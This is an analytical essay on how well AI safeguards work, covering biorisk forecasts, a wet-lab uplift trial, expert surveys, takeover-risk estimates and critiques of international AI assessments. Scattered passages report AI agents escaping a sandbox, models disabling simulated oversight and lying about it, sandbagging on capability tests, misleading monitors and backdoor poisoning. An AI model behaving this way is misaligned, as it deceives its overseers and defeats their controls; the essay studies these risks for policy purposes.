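Even perfect filtering would affect only part of the danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that information alone harms nobody, because someone must still make a biological agent and release it. It found no detailed theory or data connecting better access to information with more harm. If a lack of information rarely stops attackers, a perfect filter will prevent few attacks.

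### What people do in response

Studies of voluntary commitments and new AI laws show that companies adopt some safeguards, but they seldom show what the companies would have done without those commitments or laws. Screening of synthetic DNA orders has been tested more directly. Many suppliers say they already screen orders, but in 2024 researchers at MIT reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled their disguised orders for pieces of a dangerous virus. A law that only required suppliers to screen orders would achieve little if the screening were no better than that.

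We can't see most of what attackers do. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The safeguards therefore failed at least once, but we can't calculate how often they fail because nobody knows how many other hackers tried, gave up and went elsewhere.

No one has yet observed a safeguard reducing catastrophic harm from AI. There has been no AI-assisted epidemic so far, but this could be because the safeguards work, because few people have tried to cause one, or because current models are not much help to those who try.

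### What biology experts expect

The most detailed estimate of a safeguard's effect on a large-scale harm comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with excellent forecasting records. They first estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They then estimated it again assuming AI had gained one of 13 abilities and, for some of these abilities, assuming certain safeguards were also in place.

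| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the safeguards, developers would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models private and protect the models against attempts to get past their restrictions, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These measures cut the median risk estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%, a reduction of 68%. That drop is 89% of the risk that AI had added (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points), so an advocate could honestly quote either figure. The generalists and experts gave similar estimates of how much AI would raise the risk.

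A fall in the median doesn't tell us what effect a typical expert expects. Three invented experts show why:

| | Risk without safeguards | Risk with safeguards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Expert 2 | 1.25% | 1.2% | 4% |
| Expert 3 | 2% | 0.4% | 80% |
| Median | 1.25% | 0.4% | 4% |

The median risk falls by 68%, as in the study, even though two of the three experts expect almost no effect. The experts in the study may well have agreed more than these three. To find out, we would need each person's pair of answers, but the institute's summary gives only medians.

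Individual estimates of this kind of risk vary widely. When the institute asked 77 people a similar question later in 2025, the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Two people at opposite ends of that range could agree that safeguards would remove 68% of the risk and still differ by a factor of 200 on how many deaths that would prevent.

The forecasts also depend on the assumption that governments had imposed the rules and companies had put the protections in place. They do not account for whether governments would pass such laws, whether suppliers would obey them, or what would happen to the open models already in circulation. If the rules had half the assumed effect in practice, they would remove 34% of the risk.

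The annual risks of 1.25% and 0.4% are beliefs about two hypothetical worlds, and even a century without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence of which one we lived in. The chance of such a century is 28% (0.9875¹⁰⁰) at the higher risk and 67% (0.996¹⁰⁰) at the lower one, so it would favour the lower figure by only about 2.4 to 1.

Some experts break such beliefs into steps to make them easier to examine. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates how many people could make a dangerous virus, how many would try, how many the authorities would stop, and how often an attack would grow into an epidemic. The model covers only individuals and very small groups. In the model, their yearly chance of causing an epidemic is 0.15% today and would be 1.0% if AI enabled another tenth of people with science degrees to make viruses such as influenza and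 also helped them plan an attack. Six experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

Righetti values the extra deaths at about $100 billion a year. Safeguards that prevented a tenth of them would then be worth $10 billion a year. But the 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13%, so the benefit could be several times smaller or more than ten times larger. Righetti says any such assessment relies heavily on subjective judgement. Breaking the assessment into steps makes it easier to see where two people disagree, but several of the steps are as hard to observe as the final risk.

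### Forecasts and a laboratory trial

Predictions about nearer events can test forecasters' accuracy without waiting for an epidemic. The experts in the 2025 study did badly on one such prediction. Most thought AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model matched them when the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio ran the test in April 2025.

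However, a model's high score on a written test may not show that it can help someone do laboratory work. Anthropic makes the same point about its own models' performance on virology questions, and says evaluations need to involve real people in realistic situations. In 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial of this kind, giving 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks like those involved in reconstructing a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The rest could also use several leading AI models, some with their biological safeguards removed.

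Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the results with predictions from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists:

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
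| Median prediction overall | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

These percentages correspond to about five people in one group and four in the other. With so few successes, the trial can't rule out that AI helped. The margin of error on the difference is about 7.5 percentage points, so the results are compatible with AI raising the success rate by six points, which would nearly double it. But they are hard to reconcile with the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

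After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters estimated the risk of a major outbreak again. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps partly because the forecasters had seen one another's answers as well as the results.

If a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded in the laboratory with AI and 5% without it, the median forecaster in the survey would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, the figure would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in success, from 5% to 50%, would raise the median estimate only about fourfold. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that cut novices' success tenfold would cut the risk by much less than tenfold, because accidents and skilled attackers would remain.

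The second survey gives some reason to doubt the first survey's forecasts. In the first, the median expert said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on the test. AI did so in April 2025, yet later that year, before anyone had seen the trial's results, the second group's median was still 0.3%. The second group was made up of different people, and its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, which should have raised the estimate. The first group may have exaggerated how much the test score mattered. Or perhaps the second group was counting on the stronger safeguards that companies had introduced in the meantime, in which case its 0.3% already includes a belief that those safeguards work.

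The trial tested how much AI adds to the danger, not how much safeguards reduce it, since Active Site deliberately used some models without safeguards. But if those models gave novices little help in mid-2025, safeguards could not have blocked much help at that time. Later models may be different. The forecasters expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030, but forecasters had also expected AI's results on the virology test to come much later than they did.

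### Which measures experts favour

Other surveys cover more measures but collect less precise answers. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, listed 27 measures that AI developers could take and asked experts how far they agreed that each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as power and communications, damage to democracy, threats to public safety such as biological weapons, and harmful discrimination.

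| Measure | Share who agreed it would be effective, depending on the risk |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Outside review of a company's testing methods | 63–83% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Filtering what goes into and comes out of a model | 51–84% |

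Nearly two thirds of the experts also included independent audits among the ten measures they would combine. For each of the 27 measures, at least 91% of the experts thought it was technically feasible.

Uuk and colleagues approached 303 people for their survey, and 76 replied. Only 8% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 17% of the people approached, so the survey may have missed some practical objections. With 76 respondents, the margin of error on a figure of 70% is about ten percentage points, which is too large to rank the leading measures.

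The share of people who agree that a measure is effective doesn't show how effective it is. If everyone thought incident reporting would remove 2% of the risk, agreement could be 100%. If half thought a licensing rule would remove 60% of the risk and the other half thought it would remove none, agreement would be 50%, though the average expected reduction would be 30%.

Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator oversaw it. This was a sensible way to learn whether the precautions themselves work. But in the example of a law that covers 60% of developers, of whom 70% comply, the answers would apply only to the 40% of the risk that the precautions remove at each complying company, not to the 17% that the law removes overall. Most of the arguments over slowing AI in 2026 were about the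 conditions that the experts were told to assume.

MIT's newer survey asked for probabilities with and without mitigation, so it gives the size of an effect, which the other survey doesn't. But it didn't specify the measures, as the other survey did.

### The risk of AI takeover under different plans

For loss of control, the closest thing to a forecast of the risk with and without a policy comes from a small group of people who study the danger full time. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, estimated the chance of an AI takeover under several plans. Plan D is roughly today's world, with perhaps ten people at each leading company working to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong, enforced international agreement to slow down. He first put the risk at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, a relative reduction of about 84%.

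Greenblatt later helped write the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 that recommends a version of Plan A. By then his estimate of the risk under that plan had nearly tripled, to about 19%. His estimate for Plan D was still 45%, so the estimated relative reduction in risk from following Plan A instead fell to 58%. No government had tried Plan A in the meantime, so he can't have revised the figure because of how the plan performed.

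His co-authors expect more danger. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for businesses, collects estimates from the scenario and its supplements. Converted into risks of takeover, they are:

| | Plan D (race) | Plan A (international slowdown) | Effect of A compared with D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 45% | 19% | 58% |
| Lifland | 75% | 28% | 63% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 19–30% | 67–79% |

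Kokotajlo's Plan A figure is the range across all the authors who gave one. These three people's estimates of the risk under Plan D differ by a factor of two, but they nearly agree on the share of that risk Plan A would remove. Their agreement is unsurprising because they wrote the plan together. A critic who expects China to cheat would estimate a much smaller effect.

They agree far less about a less demanding plan, in which the leading American company spends a few months of its lead on safety. The scenario gives Greenblatt's estimate of the takeover risk under that plan as about 20% and Kokotajlo's as 70%. If these figures are comparable with those in the table, the short slowdown would remove more than half of the risk in Greenblatt's view and less than a quarter in Kokotajlo's. Moving from there to a full international agreement would lower the risk by about one more percentage point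 in Greenblatt's view and by at least 40 in Kokotajlo's. They may have made the estimates at different times and on different assumptions, so the gap is uncertain. But if it is even roughly right, they disagree about whether the agreement is worth the much greater sacrifice, mainly because they disagree about what a few months of safety work can achieve.

The authors don't ask anyone to rely on the exact numbers. Hamamoto quotes Lifland as "very much not confident" in them, though confident that Plan A is substantially better than the plans that involve racing or sabotage. Kokotajlo's own figures are hard to reconcile. He told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A was roughly 15%, which is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover alone, including his own.

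These forecasts help show what the forecasters would have to argue about. They are poor evidence that Plan A would work, because they come from the people who wrote the plan and nobody can test them. The biological forecasts are somewhat better evidence, because they come from a larger group with no plan of its own to promote, and a trial has checked one of the beliefs behind them.

### What no study has measured

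No study has measured how any AI law affects the risk of catastrophe. That effect depends on several smaller questions that researchers also know little about, though some of these would be much easier to answer.

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail together. Suppose a classifier and DNA screening each stop 90% of would-be attackers. If they fail independently, only 1% of attackers get past both. If the same skilled 10% can defeat either one, 10% get past both, and the second safeguard adds nothing. The experts who forecast a fall from 1.25% to 0.4% must have had some view about this, but tests of one safeguard at a time can't confirm it.

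A company can count the requests it blocks, but not the blocked users who then download an open model, so it can't tell how many people its safeguards divert instead of stopping. Companies could learn more by sharing information about banned accounts, but they still couldn't track anyone who ran a model privately.

A third is how much of AI's practical help a safeguard removes. Active Site's trial could be repeated with newer models and an extra group that used the same models with their safeguards on. If AI raised novices' success rate to 25% without safeguards and 10% with them, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Including the internet-only group, the trial would need about 300 people, roughly twice as many as took part in 2025. The new trial would measure how safeguards affect what novices can do, but not how many people would ever want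 to do it, which Righetti had to estimate from historical cases and experts' opinions.

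## Do expert reports on AI neglect evidence about what works?

Few legislators have time to read studies of AI safeguards, so most will rely on an *expert assessment*, a report in which a mandated panel summarises the state of knowledge for governments. Three important assessments of advanced AI appeared between November 2025 and July 2026. They cover ways to reduce the risks at length but seldom give the size of a measure's effect, and the longest has almost nothing on strict government policies such as licensing AI developers or ordering a pause.

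The longest of these reports is the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, part of a series that world leaders requested at a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, over 100 experts contributed, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It addresses three questions: what AI can do, what risks it poses, and what approaches to managing those risks exist and how effective they are. Judged by volume, the report doesn't neglect measures. Its chapter on managing risks is 50 pages long and its chapter on the risks themselves is 52, and the risk chapter also has a passage on mitigation for each of the eight kinds of risk it covers.

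### Verdicts without numbers

Much of the chapter on managing risks describes what developers and regulators do. Four tables cover 37 practices, from bug bounties (payments to people who find faults) to protection for whistleblowers. The tables name and explain each practice, with examples of its use, but have no column for its effect. The entry on acceptable use policies, for instance, describes them as rules for using a model responsibly that developers commonly publish. A legislator could use the tables to see what she might require of companies, but not to judge which requirement would reduce the risk most.

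Another table covers 17 technical safeguards, and here Bengio and colleagues do give verdicts, always in words. They call five of the safeguards effective:

| Safeguard | What they consider it effective for | Limits they note |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | Reducing accidental harm and misuse ("very effective") | Need extra computing power; some attacks get past them |
| Adversarial training (practice against attacks) | Making models resist misuse | Models can still be fragile |
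| Training on human feedback | Teaching models beneficial behaviour | Too much of it can make models deceptive or flattering |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Spotting flaws in how it reasons | Can be unreliable; models can learn to write misleading reasoning |
| Sandboxing (confining an AI agent) | Limiting the harm the agent can do | The agent can't do some tasks |

Each of these five verdicts relies on a single cited source. The authors mark two of these sources, the papers cited for human feedback and for monitoring reasoning, as industry-affiliated.

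A verdict without numbers is hard to use in a decision. Anthropic's tests of its classifiers, a kind of content filter, gave figures for both the fall in successful attacks and the extra computing power, and a regulator can weigh one against the other. If she has only "very effective" and "extra compute", she has to guess both amounts. The same chapter also includes a warning that evidence is limited on how well safeguards work across real-world uses. The two statements are compatible if filters do well in tests and nobody knows how they do elsewhere, but someone who reads only the table will miss the warning.

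The authors do give some numbers. They report, for example, that only 3% of 375 AI tools for biology had any safeguards. They also write that removing harmful examples from training data is ten times more effective than defences added later at preventing people from retraining a model for harmful purposes. This evidently refers to the experiment by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, which measured how hard an attacker has to work. An attacker who can easily do ten times as much training will still succeed, so the method doesn't necessarily prevent ten times as many attacks.

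### A verdict that aged

A sandbox keeps an agent from acting directly on the outside world, for example by blocking its internet access. The table lists only one drawback, that a confined agent is less useful, and doesn't mention that the agent might get out. That assessment seemed sound in February 2026, but five months later OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated during a test, broke into Hugging Face.

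The verdict is still true of a sandbox that holds, since an agent that can't reach the outside world can't do much harm. A rule that requires sandboxes has a smaller effect, because some will fail, and the agents most able to escape are probably also the most dangerous. If sandboxes hold for 95% of agents but the 5% that escape account for half of the risk, the rule removes only half of the risk.

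One break-in doesn't show that sandboxes usually fail, and we can't calculate a failure rate from OpenAI's count of the times it lost control of agents without knowing how many agents it tested. If the table had given the number of escape attempts in past experiments and the models involved, readers could have seen when the verdict needed updating. Bengio and colleagues had some reason for caution, since elsewhere they describe laboratory experiments in which models switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it.

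### Useful evidence under other headings

Some of the best evidence about whether measures work is in passages on other subjects. In a section on why AI is hard to govern, for example, Bengio and colleagues describe models that became 10–30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, after researchers trained them to sound warm. Yet these models scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable ones. In other experiments, models did worse than they could on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Both findings matter to a legislator considering a law that requires safety tests, because they suggest that such tests would catch fewer dangerous models than their designers hope. But Bengio and colleagues don't apply the findings to any particular law.

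Human oversight is a similar case. The table of safeguards lists it as essential in some applications and briefly notes that people trust machines too much, but the evidence for this is some 30 pages earlier, in a section on human autonomy. In an experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes if doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to find tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. A law that requires a person to approve an AI system's decisions may therefore achieve less than it seems to, and its effect may shrink as the people checking them lose practice.

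### How the authors report disagreement

Bengio and colleagues list disagreement about the risk of losing control of AI among the key points at the start of their section on it. They cite six works whose authors find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible and four whose authors find such catastrophes implausible. They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will use it. They give no probabilities, and they cite the 2023 survey of AI researchers that produced a median estimate of 5% without including that figure. For loss of control, then, the report has no numbers on either the level of risk or the effects of measures.

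Part of this disagreement is about how well monitoring works, though the section presents it as a disagreement about how likely the risk is. By its account, some of the sceptics think AI will never have the necessary abilities, while others think monitoring will detect and prevent dangerous behaviour. The second group may agree with the worried experts about how dangerous an unmonitored system would be.

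The authors give less attention to disagreement about measures, but they do report some. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that contributors differ on whether current safeguards and practices will prove adequate. They mention a "significant debate" over whether researchers can verify a model's safety by examining its internals or by mathematical proof. They also give both sides on international coordination, which can stop companies from moving to countries with weaker rules but limits each country's freedom to experiment. But on outside audits, they report only that some researchers think audits could strengthen risk management, and don't say whether anyone doubts it. For most measures, a reader can't find out who expects them to work, who doesn't, and which facts would settle the matter.

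### Enforcement, backfire and strict laws

The authors write that little is known about how to encourage or enforce the adoption of safeguards, and that outsiders have rarely checked whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. They also point out that a law that applies above a fixed amount of training computation may miss models that gain their abilities by using more computing power when they answer. But they describe the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 without mentioning the size of the penalties or the number of inspectors, which largely determine whether companies have reason to obey.

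The reports cover the risk of backfire better for technical measures than for laws. For example, training a model to produce harmless-looking reasoning can teach it to mislead its monitors, and tools that find software flaws for defenders can also help attackers. On policy, the reports warn that broad restrictions on AI's hacking abilities could slow defenders and weaken national security, and they mention in passing that firms may relocate to avoid strict rules. They don't estimate the size of any of these effects, so readers can't tell whether the effects would only weaken a measure or make it harmful.

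The chapter on managing risks does not assess government licensing for AI developers or a government-ordered pause. It mentions halting development only as something companies promise to do under their safety frameworks. The laws it describes mostly require transparency, and the policy tools it covers at greatest length, such as tax credits, public procurement and liability, are meant to encourage investment in society's ability to withstand harm. Licensing and pauses were not obscure ideas. A widely discussed proposal for a pause dates from 2023, and California's legislature passed the much stricter SB 1047 in 2024. A legislator voting on Amodei's waiting period in late 2026 would have found nothing in the chapter on how much a delay reduces the risk.

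### The November 2025 update

Three months before the main report, Bengio and colleagues published an update solely about technical safeguards and risk management. In the foreword, Bengio writes that it is "often uncertain" how effective current measures are at preventing harm. One reason the update gives is that new models arrive so quickly that researchers struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect systematic data on them.

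The update highlights the success rate of attackers who get ten attempts, and research in which as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data made the model misbehave in response to particular prompts. The number needed didn't depend on the model's size, which suggests that larger models gain no protection from their larger training sets. The update also highlights a study that collected over 60,000 successful attacks. We can learn little from that count about how well the defences work unless we also know how many attacks failed.

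According to the update, filtering dangerous material out of training data seems to prevent complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, better than simple ones, such as writing offensive text. This finding is more useful than a general verdict because it concerns when the measure works. Even without exact figures, a regulator can conclude that filtering is worth considering for biological risks and is a poor choice for hate speech.

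The update's main advice, implied by a diagram of Swiss cheese slices that also appears in the 2026 report, is to layer safeguards. Each safeguard has holes, but a threat has to get through every layer to cause harm, so layers offer "much stronger protection" than any single safeguard. As with classifiers and DNA screening, that depends on whether the layers fail against the same attackers. The 2026 report compares the approach to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing together against infectious disease, but a human attacker, unlike a virus, would study the defences and look for a way around all of them.

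### The United Nations panel

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) covers far more subjects in fewer pages. Its 40 authors, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs, discuss health, education, jobs, human rights and culture as well as catastrophe. The section on management, governance and reliability takes up about three of the 18 pages of findings by subject. A comprehensive report will follow in 2027 and may cover these topics at greater length.

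The summary is the bluntest of the three documents about the evidence on government and industry measures. The panel writes that dozens of governance instruments are already in use, but that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". It adds that methods for evaluating AI are underdeveloped and that institutions able to assess risks independently barely exist. The United Nations (2026) warned when it released the report that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. This warning does judge whether measures are adequate, but it gives no size or date for the shortfall, so it can't help a government choose between them.

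The panel is more confident about some economic policies. It writes that AI could create new kinds of work if countries invest in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions, but risks widening inequality if they do not. As support, it notes that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. That figure does not show that investment in skills created the new kinds of work. Bengio and colleagues report mixed results from studies of retraining, one of the most obvious ways to invest in skills. Although Bengio chaired both groups, a minister who read only the United Nations summary would have a more favourable view of such programmes.

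### The evidence dilemma

All three documents describe a field in which evidence comes late, and two of them name this problem. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues call it the "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt "ineffective or unnecessary regulations" if they act before they have strong evidence, but they may allow serious harm if they wait.

Whether a rule is unnecessary, because the danger was small all along, is a separate dispute from whether it is ineffective, because it doesn't reduce the danger. A government that waits two years before requiring safety tests will probably learn a good deal about how dangerous the new models are. But most evidence about a law's effect comes from passing it, so unless another government adopts such a rule in the meantime, the government that waits will learn much less about whether companies obey the rule or whether inspectors notice cheating.

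This makes the dilemma less severe for measures that a government can try on a small scale or for a limited time. The 2026 report's section on resilience likewise describes a cycle of forecasting a measure's effects, piloting it, evaluating it and measuring the outcome after its full introduction. The method doesn't suit every measure. Governments can't pilot a worldwide pause on a small scale, and a temporary rule may gain supporters who keep it in force after it has failed.

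In its summary, the United Nations panel describes the dilemma differently, writing that governments need evidence to make good decisions but that it may be too late by the time the evidence exists. This description leaves out the danger of adopting a measure that fails or does harm. Secretary-General António Guterres drew the natural conclusion from it at the launch and urged leaders to act "without delay". He may well be right, but the argument for speed is stronger if the measures on offer are likely to work, and the panel itself says that few people have measured whether they do.

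### Did the authors pass over evidence they could have used?

The reports contain little about the effects of measures, possibly because their authors overlooked existing studies, few studies exist, their mandate rules the subject out, or the effects are too hard to measure.

The 2026 report has a cut-off of December 2025 and uses much of the relevant work from before that date. Its section on biological risks cites *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, the test on which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, and several studies of how much AI helps novices. Its chapter on managing risks mentions a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. This is apparently the work by Wang and colleagues, though the report leaves out the scores.

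The clearest omission is in the report's section on biological risks, which doesn't cite a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. Biology experts in the survey estimated the risk of a major epidemic with and without certain safeguards, and so how much those safeguards would help. The report does include forecasts of what AI will be able to do, which the institute helped to produce.

Two other results are missing from the places where a reader would look for them. The report lists screening of DNA orders among both the mitigations for biological risks and the measures to make society more resilient, but neither passage mentions the 2024 test in which nearly every supplier filled MIT researchers' disguised orders. The chapter on managing risks also gives no results from the survey by Uuk and colleagues on which measures experts consider effective.

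These omissions matter, but they don't explain most of the shortage of evidence about what works, since all three results would fit on one page. The two surveys record what experts believe, and the report may reasonably have given such beliefs less weight than experiments, although it includes forecasts of AI's abilities. The omission of the DNA result is harder to justify, because it comes from a test of a measure that the report lists as a way to stop dangerous sequences before anyone can order or produce them.

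### Is there little evidence to report?

Bengio and colleagues probably say little about whether laws work because there is little evidence yet. They write that new legal requirements, such as those in California and South Korea, are too recent for anyone to assess their effect on companies' practices or on harm. This was true at the time, since California's SB 53 took effect only a month before the report came out. They also found little concrete evidence on whether measures to make society more resilient work against harms from AI, and many of their examples come from older problems such as disease outbreaks and ordinary cyberattacks.

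Some of the shortage of evidence is due to a lack of funding. The UK AI Security Institute's grants for research on protecting society from AI totalled at most £4 million, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. OpenAI's foundation has since pledged $25 billion to causes that include AI resilience, but the pledge will produce findings only once some of the money is spent on research.

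Companies also have evidence that they don't publish, such as how many requests their filters block, how often their tests find problems, and what they changed as a result. The 2026 report lists such "information asymmetries" among the main obstacles for policymakers. Many of the rules now in force were also never designed to produce evidence, as the United Nations panel's remark about governance instruments implies. For example, the White House obtained its voluntary commitments without setting up any way to monitor them, so expert panels have no monitoring results to summarise.

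However, a lack of evidence is a poor reason to leave out a measure. The report could have included a short entry on licensing, explaining that nobody has tested it on AI developers, what its supporters and critics expect, and what evidence would help decide between them. It did almost the same for resilience measures, which get eight pages despite the lack of evidence.

### What the mandate allows

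Bengio and colleagues state that the report keeps to the facts and makes no specific policy recommendations so that governments can work from the same scientific foundation and still act on their own communities' values and needs. They also expect different regions to accept different levels of risk. The countries that nominated advisers include China, India, Brazil and Germany, and a report that endorsed one country's laws would probably lose the support of some of the others.

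The United Nations panel works under a similar rule. The General Assembly gave it a strictly scientific mandate, and its findings are supposed to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". According to the United Nations' *AI explained*, governments can use the panel's reports when they develop policy, and they then discuss what to do in a separate forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's mandate also requires it to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, and the wording doesn't limit this to disagreements about risk.

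These are good reasons not to tell governments what to do, but they don't prevent anyone from estimating what a policy would achieve. A government could accept an estimate that licensing would cut a risk by a tenth, or by nothing if developers can move abroad, and still reject licensing because it cares a great deal about economic growth. Deciding how much growth to give up for safety requires a value judgment. Estimating how often inspectors catch a company that cheats is a factual matter, even if the answer varies by country.

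The authors don't apply the rule strictly themselves. They call content filters very effective, which is a judgement about a measure. In the section on open-weight models, they write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", which is a recommendation, although a mild one that few people would dispute.

The mandate may still indirectly influence what the authors cover. If they found that licensing worked, many readers would take this as support for licensing. Advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations comment on the drafts, so authors who want to keep everyone's support have some reason to avoid the most contested policies. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits their coverage. They discuss technical safeguards and company practices at length, transparency laws briefly, and licensing and pauses not at all.

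### Are the effects too hard to measure?

Some evidence about AI risks and safeguards is hard to collect. Researchers who want to know how much AI helps people make biological weapons can't ask volunteers to make them. Bengio and colleagues explain that even publishing such a study might break national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes, such as growing a low-risk bacterium, but they can't be sure that the results apply to weapons. The best data on governments' own use of AI is often classified. Cyberattacks are easier to observe, but a rise in their number might be due to AI or to better detection. If attacks fell after a new safeguard came in, it would also be unclear whether the safeguard was the cause.

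This is a good explanation for why nobody can say how many deaths a safeguard has prevented. It is much weaker for the earlier steps, because researchers have already measured whether a company has published the risk ratings it promised, how many attacks get past a filter, and how many DNA suppliers check their orders.

Difficulty also can't explain why Bengio and colleagues wrote so much more about losing control of AI than about the policies meant to prevent it. No one has observed such a catastrophe either, yet they give it eight pages. They make the problem manageable by splitting it into three conditions: AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gave them the opportunity. They then report what experiments have found about each condition and where evidence is lacking. They could analyse a licensing law the same way,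 by asking whether developers would apply for licences, whether inspectors would notice those who didn't, and whether a licence's conditions would prevent an accident.

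## How do other fields assess whether measures work?

Governments chose between measures against toxic chemicals, ozone loss, climate change and disease long before they worried about AI. Experts in those fields have developed ways to tell governments what a measure is likely to achieve, and people who write AI assessments could borrow from each field.

### Start from the options

In 1983 the US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, published a guide to risk assessment known as the Red Book. It kept the study of a risk conceptually separate from the choice of what to do about it, to guard against officials pressing scientists for convenient answers. The council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), which advised the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), kept that separation but proposed changing the order of the work.

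Suppose the agency hears that a solvent may be harming factory workers. Traditionally, its scientists would begin by asking how likely and how serious the harm is. The committee wanted the agency to begin with the options for dealing with the solvent, including doing nothing. Scientists would then estimate how much each option would lower the risk and whether it would raise any other risk. Before officials decided, the scientists would check that their results were good enough to tell the options apart, and go back to planning if they weren't.

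The main argument for this order is that a study of a risk alone has no natural stopping point. Scientists can spend years refining a number when no plausible value of it would change the decision. The committee also warned that a single best estimate can hide the choice that officials face. Take the light and strict rules from the earlier example, which cost 5 and 20 and remove 10% and 25% of the risk of losing 1,000. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 16% or zero:

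| | Light rule | Strict rule | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk 16% | 11 | 20 | 0 |
| Risk zero | −5 | −20 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who reports only the average risk, 8%, will steer legislators to the light rule, which is the best choice if they must act at once. But at each of the two possible risks, another option is better. An assessor who started from the options would notice this, and could add that finding out the true risk first would be worth up to 7.

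The National Research Council also answered the objection that whoever draws up the list of options can control the result, and that an industry with its own engineers and lawyers can get an option onto the list more easily than the people who live beside its factory. The committee agreed, but pointed out that officials can already narrow the choice quietly by asking scientists to study a single plan. It wanted the agency to respond in writing to every option anyone suggested. The same rule would help with AI. A panel that considered only transparency laws could find the best one without learning whether licensing would have been better. Having to explain why it left licensing out would make that omission harder.

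Another objection is that comparing many options takes too long. The committee replied that most of the work goes into building a model of the risk, and that adding an option to the model takes little extra time. This is plausible for a chemical, because each option changes the dose people breathe or swallow, and the same curve relating dose to harm can be used for all of them. It is less plausible for AI, because a testing law and a limit on chips work in such different ways that each may need a new model.

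Critics might also fear that scientists who know the options will bend their results to suit officials. The committee thought hiding the options from scientists would offer little protection, since officials could still order them to make a risk look smaller. It recommended publishing the assumptions and having independent reviewers examine some decisions every year.

The committee expected the change to take a long time and worried that budget cuts would prevent the agency from carrying it out. The agency adopted much of the advice on planning in 2014. But Congress kept the old sequence for industrial chemicals. A 2016 law requires the agency to decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk before it considers the cost of acting on it.

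### Ask engineers what is feasible

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that protects the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1979 studies, the Rand Corporation estimated that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25%, whatever the price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the limit at 50%. Governments agreed to cuts of 50% in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and within 15 years the world had cut its use of ozone-depleting chemicals by 95%.

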